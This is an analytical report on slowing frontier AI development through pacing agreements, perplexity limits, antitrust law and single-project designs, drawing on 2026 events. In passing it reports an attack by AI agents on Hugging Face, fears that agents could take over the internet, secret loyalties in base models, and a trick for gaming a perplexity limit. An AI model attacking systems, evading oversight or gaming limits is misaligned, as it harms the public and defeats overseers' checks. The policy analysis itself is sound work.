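The firms don't need a contract or even a meeting if each expects the others to notice a price cut and respond. Real firms have different costs and products, so agreement is harder than the table suggests.

### From prices to pace

An agreement to slow AI development works in much the same way. Suppose each developer gets *c* per round while everyone keeps the agreement, a cheat gets *d* for one round, and everyone gets *p* per round once they are all racing. They keep the agreement if:

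δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − p)

In the earlier example of a race as a prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs were 3, 4 and 2, so the agreement holds if δ is at least 0.5. If the payoff from cheating were 6 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 0.75.

Pace is harder to agree on than price in one way. A shop that cuts its prices can't stop its rivals from doing the same, but a developer that cheats might build AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to catch up. If the cheater kept getting 4 in every later round, no amount of patience would make the agreement worth keeping. But developers that fear a disaster have their own reasons to slow down. If racing alone were worth only 2.5, as in the earlier trust dilemma, no developer that trusted the others would want to cheat.

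Unlike prices, training runs are hidden from outsiders, so an agreement on pace needs inspectors. What the inspectors learn can also help developers keep other agreements. For example, if the inspectors tell every developer how close its rivals are to releasing their next models, and no release is due for four months, each developer can safely delay its own release or raise its prices. The developers would learn much less if the inspectors reported only whether each developer was within the agreed limit.

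### What the developers might agree on

The effect on outsiders depends on what the developers coordinate.

| Subject of the agreement | What outsiders could gain | What outsiders could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests and incident reports | Comparable results and earlier warnings | A second opinion, if everyone uses the same flawed test |
| Pace | Time to prepare laws and defences | Better products sooner, and the chance that a newcomer overtakes the leaders |
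| Who gets access | Fewer dangerous models in criminals' hands | Another supplier if one turns them away |
| Prices or customers | Nothing | Low prices and the ability to threaten to leave |

Agreements on access could do the most to concentrate power. A newspaper investigating a government can't turn to a second developer if all of them have agreed to refuse it. But the same kind of agreement could solve the substitution problem. In the earlier illustration, four developers deciding separately had only a 6% chance of all refusing a government's improper request. If they decided jointly, with the same odds as one developer alone, the chance would be 50%. Together they would then have something close to a sole developer's veto, and might likewise use it for their own ends.

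### A conditional pledge and a petition

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on a verified pause in AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Anthropic as the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. The company warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to Lawfare, Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same.

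That promise required nothing of Anthropic until the others acted, and it did not specify how many others had to act. Based on the index scores from August, "at or near the frontier" could mean two developers or ten, and four of the ten were Chinese.

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios counted more than 1,200 signatures, while *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives 1,134. The signatories asked the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development, and said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the petition was not purely a staff protest, but the signatories could not commit their employers to anything.

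By August, both Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Each may have found it easier to wait because it could see the other waiting. They could also have had separate reasons, such as fear of their own models, a shortage of computing power or a wish to save money before selling shares. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, just as they can't easily tell whether two shops charging the same high price are colluding.

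### Amodei's essay and the talks among rivals

In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to calls to slow down by saying the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

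Dario Amodei published a fuller plan the following weekend. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed.
2. Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
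3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's two main reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that a similar group might be able to take over the whole internet within six to 12 months. Training would continue under the plan, but an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

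Altman quickly supported the essay. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that on 15 September OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The talks therefore probably began before the essay, and the public learned of them only when a participant chose to mention them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, called the leaders' plans "a cartel by another name".

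OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* then called for common measurements and incident reports. The voluntary White House accord, with its regular meetings on safety standards, followed a week later.

### A standards body and three endgames

In October, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) reports that the authority would support outside evaluators and help set up incident reporting. The companies disagreed about whether it should also test models itself or leave that to others.

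Altman discussed three more drastic possibilities with OpenAI's staff that month, The Information first reported in *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The first was an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the second, the leading developers would merge or do their frontier research through a single body, which would supply models to the participating countries. In the third, one company would get far enough ahead to stop everyone else. According to Huxiu, Altman preferred the inspectorate and strongly disliked the third option. But he said OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for others to agree.

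That October, Anthropic promised to propose a policy on the speed of AI research by 15 January 2027, or to explain why it would not.

### OpenAI's limit and Anthropic's answer

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a more specific kind of agreement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity, the measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a shared yardstick. Developers would promise not to cross a common limit until people could better understand and monitor AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Pachocki expected new transformative abilities at a log perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. Parekh read OpenAI's chart as putting its unreleased model at about 0.73, so that range may have been only one or two models away.

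Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Rivals could use the same figures to keep an agreement or to plan how to win.

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic also took two steps alone. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a typical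 score.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked all frontier developers to accept limits on how far AI could exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safeguards improved. They said they wanted shared rules because OpenAI had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September "at a real competitive cost". Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

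On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer answered with the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan was eager to work on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. First, it describes a model after pre-training, so it misses what the model learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training results but capability scores of 127 and 149. Second, a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Third, developers could spend the delay finding better training methods.

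The two leading developers had published similar charts and said they wanted to cooperate, but they had not agreed on a number, an inspector or a penalty.

### Would a perplexity limit hold?

The two companies' figures are hard to compare because their models split text into tokens, the pieces a model reads, differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total error of 300. If one splits the page into 400 tokens and the other into 500, their errors per token are 0.75 and 0.60. A minimum allowed error of 0.70 per token would stop only the second. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could fix this fairly easily by testing every model on a shared dataset.

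Cheating would be harder to prevent. A developer could train a highly capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would then assign very low probability to ordinary text containing that letter, and its high perplexity would put it well within the limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones, and it may not always be clear whether a new training method counts as cheating.

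Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, which is progress that developers have made but not yet used. If researchers keep discovering better methods during a slowdown, a developer that breaks the agreement can apply those methods all at once. In the formula for pacing, an overhang raises *d*, the payoff from cheating, so the agreement becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts. They would therefore also limit research into better pre-training methods, which would require inspectors to see much more of each company's work.

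Even a limit that everyone obeyed might only partly slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models. If closed models behaved similarly, a limit could at most halve the rate of progress, for example from 14 points a year to about seven. Nobody knows whether closed models would behave this way, especially once developers had put all their effort into the methods that remained legal. Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit if a reasonable outside body enforces it, because developers could add to it later.

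### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Critics think a slowdown could keep the current leaders ahead just as others are trying to catch up, as Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*. The Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption from competition law were asking for barriers to entry. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that only rich companies could afford mandatory safety tests.

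Amodei had answered this charge in August. Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow only the very best models and place no limits on those catching up. Slowing the leaders would hurt them commercially and help challengers, including open-weight developers. Amodei also pointed out that California's SB 53 exempts small companies.

The reply works well for the cost of testing. If tests cost $20 million a year, they would take 20% of revenue at a company with $100 million in revenue, but only 4% at SB 53's threshold of $500 million.

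A limit works less well for reducing the lead. Suppose the leader scores 174, a challenger scores 160, and the challenger gains 14 points a year. If a limit keeps the leader at 174 for six months, the gap shrinks from 14 points to 7. But if the leader uses those months to discover methods worth 7 points, it can restore the whole gap soon after the limit rises. A challenger that learns by copying the leader's models would also have less to copy in the meantime.

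A limit that applied to every developer would let challengers catch up with the leaders but not overtake them. The leaders would keep their customers and data centres, and might earn more because they would not have to replace their models so often. A challenger's investors could reasonably complain about this. But for anyone worried about power concentration, several developers at the limit would be safer than one far beyond it. The danger is that the leaders could also use the rules to decide who may join them.

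### When several developers count as one

An agreement can take away one part of a developer's independence and leave the rest. For example, if four developers needed one another's permission to train a larger model, they would in effect be one project when making decisions about training, but they could still expose abuse independently if each remained free to publish evidence against the others.

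An agreement on pace could make developers watch one another more closely, since each would lose if a rival secretly broke it. But a developer that valued the agreement might also keep quiet about a breach, because exposing it could restart the race. A rule that members settle complaints privately would make the problem much worse, because it could keep all of them quiet at once, as a shared landlord or government could.

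Coordination becomes consolidation when the members control who may compete or what others may know. The proposed standards authority could become either. If it published its tests and let an outside evaluator apply them equally to everyone, a company such as Cohere could reach the frontier without its rivals' permission. If the three founders ran the tests and could block a release, Cohere would need their consent, and adding a fourth or fifth founder would not make the authority independent.

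Kaplan describes OpenAI's idea as a limit that each developer would adopt individually, so any of them could presumably abandon it. That freedom would preserve their independence, but it would also let a developer leave just when it had the most to gain from racing. Requiring public notice several months before a larger training run would give the others time to respond without giving them a veto.

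## What competition law lets rival developers agree on

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, bans many agreements between rivals because a few companies acting together can cause much of the same harm as a monopoly. The ban helps keep developers independent, but it could also stop them from agreeing to pause dangerous research.

In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains trade a little, since a company that promises its chips to one buyer can't sell them to another. Courts therefore apply Section 1 only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win receive three times what they lost.

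### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only when two or more companies agree, so one developer can slow its own research without breaking it. Companies may also watch one another and behave alike without agreeing to. For example, firms that keep prices high only because each expects the others to respond to a cut are usually acting legally. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a suit against regional phone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because the complaint described similar behaviour but gave no facts suggesting an agreement.

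An agreement doesn't have to be written. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Court held that accepting an invitation to join a common plan counted as an agreement. A chief executive who publicly offers to slow down if rivals do the same takes some legal risk, particularly if the rivals say yes and then slow down.

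### Why a joint pause looks like a cartel

Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing each agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

A joint pause resembles an agreement to limit output. If AI developers agree to train no new models for six months, their customers wait longer for better ones, much as customers get less oil and pay more for it when oil producers agree to pump less. The antitrust researcher Nicholas Felstead argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

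Courts sometimes weigh the effects of an agreement to limit output instead of condemning it automatically. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives two possible reasons: judges may have little experience with that kind of agreement, or an industry may be unable to offer its product without one. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court weighed the effects of a cap on televised college football games because teams must agree on some rules to play at all, but it still struck the cap down. AI developers could point to judges' inexperience with AI, but they can build models without one another's agreement.

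### The engineers who pleaded safety

Even if a court weighed the benefits and harms of a pause, it might not count safety as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and judges could not make an exception for engineering. Under this reasoning, a company can defend an agreement by showing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition is dangerous.

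The case for pacing relies heavily on the same argument that failed for the engineers, because developers say that rivalry makes them cut corners. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who aren't customers. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mostly scale. Developers might do better to argue that cooperation improves what customers can buy. A pause wouldn't fit that argument, but shared safety tests would fit it well because they let customers compare models.

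### Three designs for a pause

Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Testers would check each frontier model for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and other developers would stop work on similar models. They would resume work once they had added safeguards that met agreed thresholds.

| Design | What each developer promises | Legal risk |
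|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone | Nothing, though the public may press it to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Separate contracts with a shared auditor | To pause if its own model or a rival's similar model fails the auditor's tests | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a pact |
| A formal pact | To its rivals, that it will commission tests, report failures and pause | High, because a court may treat it as a limit on output |

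The shared auditor makes the arrangement look less like a cartel, since no developer signs anything with a competitor. But a failure at one company still stops work at another, so a court could treat the separate contracts as a single agreement. Felstead thinks an independent auditor using objective tests, with no discretion over the result, would give developers a reasonable argument for the rule of reason. Developers could reduce the legal risk further if each contract stopped only the developer whose own model had failed, but that would weaken the scheme, because a rival with a nearly identical model could carry on.

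The features that make a pause work are also good evidence against it in court. Firm commitments show that the developers agreed, notices to rivals show that they communicated about the pause, inspections show what the terms were, and penalties show that they meant to enforce those terms. Inspectors would discourage cheating, but their reports would also give plaintiffs a detailed record of the agreement.

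Antitrust law therefore gives developers a reason to prefer vague promises that nobody checks. It may also encourage them to coordinate through speeches and social media posts, which are harder to challenge in court and give the public less assurance that anyone has slowed down.

### Agreements short of a pause

Other kinds of safety cooperation carry much less legal risk. Felstead thinks courts would probably let developers test one another's models and share incident reports in most cases. The risk would be greater if developers exchanged release dates or pricing plans along with the safety data. They also couldn't agree on a minimum price for their safest models, even if they spent the extra money on safety research. Two developers couldn't agree that one would take business customers and the other consumers, even to avoid duplicating work.

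OpenAI's old promise to assist a rival that comes close to AGI shows how little can separate a unilateral decision from an agreement between competitors. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), OpenAI could probably lawfully stop competing on its own initiative. But the rival would presumably have to accept its assistance, and the two would then have an agreement that might limit output.

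A joint refusal to serve a government could also be legally risky. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. Developers that jointly refused to help with mass surveillance would have a better defence, because they wouldn't be asking for more money. But the risk might still discourage them from refusing jointly, which is the most direct way to keep a government that one developer refuses from turning to another.

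### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

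The plaintiffs rely mainly on public statements. Amodei published the essay on pacing on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. The plaintiffs also cite the July petition by AI company employees as a sign that the coordination began earlier.

The replies to Amodei look a little like the distributors' response in *Interstate Circuit*, since rivals openly welcomed a common plan, but the distributors also changed how they did business. An executive who praises an essay has not promised to train models at any particular pace, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released stronger models in October and November. The petition is weaker evidence because it asked the government to act. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected rivals who lobby together, even for rules that would reduce competition.

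The private safety talks that OpenAI revealed three days before the suit could matter more. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages and find out whether anyone made a firmer promise. The judge does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the companies can probably still argue that the complaint describes no agreement.

Even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers. If a slowdown cost 20 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, their losses would be $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million. Under American law, the plaintiffs could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies. Felstead therefore expects fear of years in court to discourage cooperation that judges might eventually allow.

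### A waiver for safety talks

In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. Some senators had already taken up the idea and at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

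What rival developers could agree on under a waiver depends on its breadth. Felstead's longer paper describes a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. The bill would protect companies that exchanged information or assistance to reduce the risks from frontier models, and would also let the government ask a court to stop any abuse. It would clearly cover a warning about a dangerous model, but it is much less clear that it would cover a promise to stop training.

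Felstead also suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already stops courts from treating joint research as automatically illegal and can limit damages to the actual loss. The Act does not now cover agreements that limit output. Congress could extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. Subscribers could still sue, but a court would have to weigh the pause's benefits and harms, and damages in the example could fall from $720 million to $240 million.

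The companies reportedly asked for more than this. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in *Washington Monthly*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and favour structuring safety talks without one until Washington has better leadership. An American precedent gives their suspicion some support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large carmakers of using a joint research programme on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would reduce it. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. An exemption would have made the programme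 harder for the government to challenge.

### Guidance from the agencies

Guidance would be quicker than a new law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. By July 2026 they were working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead wants the update to explain when the agencies would weigh the effects of a pause instead of treating it as illegal *per se*.

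The old guidelines generally presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. In August 2026, six developers were within six months of the lead. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had worked together, exactly three would have remained, two of them Chinese. With only four developers in the industry, no two could have qualified for the presumption. It also didn't apply to agreements that were illegal *per se*, so it might never have protected an agreement to pause.

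Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Either kind of guidance would reduce the risk of a federal challenge more than the risk of other lawsuits. Private plaintiffs could still sue, as the subscribers did in September, and so could state attorneys general. A new administration could also reverse the government's position.

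The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of the unnamed experts it quoted nevertheless welcomed guidance, though they opposed a formal exemption. One warned that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that restricted competition. Another cited the engineers' case and feared that if agencies traded competition for safety, they would soon be asked to trade it for other goals. A third preferred to regulate frontier AI directly. The Chamber gave no count of the answers, so they are more useful for their arguments than as a poll.

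### Supervised talks and a duty to pause

Inviting officials to the talks would make it harder for developers to discuss prices, but it wouldn't make an illegal agreement legal. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Court replied that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised.

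The Defense Production Act lets the US government approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow an approved agreement a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. It might be able to approve an AI pause in the same way if Congress keeps the Act in force, but the president would then gain considerable influence over every participating developer.

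Felstead considers a statutory duty the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. If a law required developers to stop training at a certain level of capability, each would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. The law would also bind developers that had refused to join such an agreement.

| Remedy | Could it cover a pause? | Would it block private suits? |
|---|---|---|
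| Narrow waiver for safety talks | Probably not | Yes, for the talks |
| Amended research law | Yes, if narrowly defined | No, but it would limit damages |
| Agency guidance | Yes, as a statement of how the agencies would judge one | No |
| Approved agreement under the Defense Production Act | Perhaps | It would give companies a defence |
| Statutory duty to pause | Yes | Yes, for pauses that the law required |

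A duty to pause would reduce the developers' independence the least, because they wouldn't have to negotiate with one another. A modest combination of a waiver for urgent safety warnings and guidance for shared tests might be more realistic. Neither should cover prices, customers or joint decisions about who may use a model.

### The same agreement in Europe

A joint pause would be similarly suspect under European Union law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit "production, markets, technical development, or investment" among those it prohibits. The article can apply to American companies if their agreement affects the European market, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust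 better than the law required.

The treaty also offers a clearer route to approval. Companies can defend an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. In 1999 the Commission allowed manufacturers to stop selling their least efficient washing machines, partly because society would benefit from less pollution. AI developers could argue that their customers would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe along with everyone else. But the manufacturers still competed to sell better machines, and AI developers would find it harder to compete by improving their products during a pause.

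## Arrangements between one project and many

A law can bind rival developers without any agreement between them. Besides ordering a pause, it could reserve the riskiest stage of AI development for one project and leave the rest to competing companies, or it could require the leading developer to share what it has built. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought sketch four arrangements of this kind in a sentence or two each, leaving most of the practical questions open.

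### A project that only trains base models

In this design, a single project does all the frontier pre-training in the West and tests the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. It must then share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which adapt them and sell access to the public.

Only the project could do larger pre-training runs, so no Western company could get ahead by rushing one. The project would have no customers to overcharge and no profits to spend on lobbying. Its inspectors could also check fairly easily that it was staying out of other businesses.

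The companies would still compete over post-training. If Ivanov's estimate of progress without better pre-training held for their models, those models would improve at about half the present rate, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

The project would also need to do some post-training itself. Testers can't tell how well a model could hack until someone has trained it to act on a computer, and the project would probably want AI researchers of its own. So its staff could have the best AI in the country for research and hacking while the companies sold something slightly weaker. The ban on selling products would do much more to limit the project's commercial power than to limit its exclusive access to this AI.

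Cotton-Barratt suggests a similar design but warns that it still has a single point of control, and would want careful oversight of the decision to keep supplying many companies on equal terms. A secret loyalty in the base model could also reach every company's products. The companies would be more likely to find it if they received the weights than if they could only query the model.

The project could easily end this arrangement, and others would struggle to stop it. It could drop a company that criticised it, or persuade the government to let it sell its own products. By then the companies might have lost their pre-training teams and would need a long time to rebuild them. The project's growth could also be planned from the start, as in Belfield's plan for an allied partnership, which has a late phase in which the remaining private and national developers could join completely if the partnership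 went well.

### Permission to train a much stronger model

Several developers could instead keep training their own models but be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable one. This would slow the race at the most dangerous steps and keep several groups of experts who could examine one another's work. It could also give legal force to limits like those OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026.

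If the body approved whoever applied first, developers would race to apply. It could avoid this by opening each step on a fixed date to every developer that had passed its safety review. A developer that passed three months before that date would then gain nothing over one that passed the day before it. But the leader might have to wait even if its safeguards were excellent.

The body would also have to judge a model's strength before the model existed. Kaplan says pre-training loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pre-training. A developer could submit such a forecast with its application. The forecast would not include gains from reinforcement learning, so the body would also need to approve large reinforcement learning runs.

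A limit on raw computing power would be simpler but would go out of date. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better measure for pacing, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently. If efficiency tripled every year, then after two years a limit of 10^27 operations would allow a model that originally needed 9 × 10^27.

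Members of Congress had drafted several versions of central approval by December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them:

- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, make developers keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow.
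- The MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Hadshar and Davidson's design, because rules that require permission only for release would still let a developer train a much stronger model and use it internally. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, when the best models would have gained another 21 points at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Well before then, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work.

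A stricter bill shows how much power the approving body could have. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a single cabinet secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" and could move the threshold as the technology changed. This would keep the threshold from going out of date, but the secretary could also set it just low enough to cover the next model from a developer the president dislikes.

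Congress could end central approval by repealing the law, and the approving body could end it in practice by approving everything. Either way, the developers would still exist, though they might start racing again. The body could also approve only one developer, which would reduce several projects to one without a merger.

### Cheap access to the leader's models

Hadshar and Davidson also consider what a government could do if one developer pulls far ahead. It could require the developer to sell cheap online access to models close to its best. The developer would run the models, a regulator would set the price, and other companies would build products with them. This would stop the developer from keeping advanced AI to itself or charging whatever it liked.

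The price rule would have to cover the leader's own products. Suppose the leader charges other companies $10 to answer a batch of questions and sells its own finished service for $9. A company that builds on the model and matches that price loses money on every sale, however good its product is. The economist Korinek treats vertical integration, in which one company works at several stages of production, as one of two main concerns for competition in AI. A regulator could require the leader to charge outsiders no more than it charges its own product division.

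Online access is safer than sharing weights in one respect, because the leader can watch for misuse and block criminals. But the leader could use the same power against a newspaper or a rival, so the law would need to list the permitted reasons for refusing a customer and provide a quick appeal.

Rivals would benefit more if they could train their own models on the leader's answers. Leaders usually object to this, so lawmakers would have to specify whether it was allowed. Without that right, cheap access would spread the benefits of AI but do little to help rivals catch up.

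This is the easiest of the four arrangements to undo. The leader could cut off a customer within minutes, or quietly give it slower service and a weaker model. A regulator could look for this hidden downgrading by sending the same test questions from ordinary customers' accounts and from the leader's own offices.

### Selling rivals an older model

A stronger rule would require the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for the quality of the methods, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute.

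Suppose the leader's effective compute grows tenfold every year. It trains a model with 1 unit in January 2027, one with 10 units in January 2028 and one with 100 in January 2029. A rival stuck at the 2027 level would then be two years and a factor of 100 behind. Under the rule, it could buy the 2028 model and be one year and a factor of ten behind.

If effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the model for sale is this many years old:

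Lag = 1 / log₁₀(*g*)

A tenfold gap in effective compute is a lag of about 20 months if effective compute grows fourfold a year, and six months if it grows hundredfold. Faster progress shortens the lag but doesn't narrow the gap, and a tenfold advantage might be enough to dominate everyone else if AI had just crossed some important threshold. Hadshar and Davidson think measures like these could make the leader very unlikely to gain a decisive advantage, but they expect the leader to remain hugely powerful.

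The rule would have changed little in 2026. Six developers were within six months of the lead that August, so most would have had no use for a year-old model. The rule would matter more if one developer pulled far ahead of the others.

The leader could weaken the rule by skipping sizes. If it went straight from a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute to one trained with 50, the newest model it was required to sell would be the first, and the gap would be fiftyfold. The law could require it to also train a model with exactly a tenth of the larger model's effective compute, which would add roughly 10% to the cost of training. Inspectors would also need to see unreleased models, or the leader could pretend that it had nothing better than its best public model.

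A model's weights do not include the methods for training the next model, but rivals can often work out some of these themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. Several developers followed OpenAI's first reasoning model with their own within months, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI doubts that such copying is enough to close the gap, so a rival might still need to buy the leader's weights every year.

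Such dependence could reduce the number of real alternatives. If old weights were cheap, some developers might stop pre-training and build on the leader's model, inheriting any flaws or secret loyalties it contained, though they could also study the weights closely and might find those flaws. A fair price would cover a good share of the training cost, so that buying was not always much cheaper than competing.

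### Theft and misuse of sold weights

Selling weights creates more places to steal them from. Five buyers, each with the same 1% annual risk as the leader, would raise the annual chance of a theft to 5.9%, as with the six developers in the earlier example. The best model would be no easier to steal than before. The government could also forbid sales to companies with poor security, though strict requirements might leave few buyers.

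A thief or a dishonest buyer could then remove the model's safeguards, often with very little computing power, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A one-year delay would at least give defenders time to fix the weaknesses the model could exploit, but they might have only weeks if progress became ten times faster.

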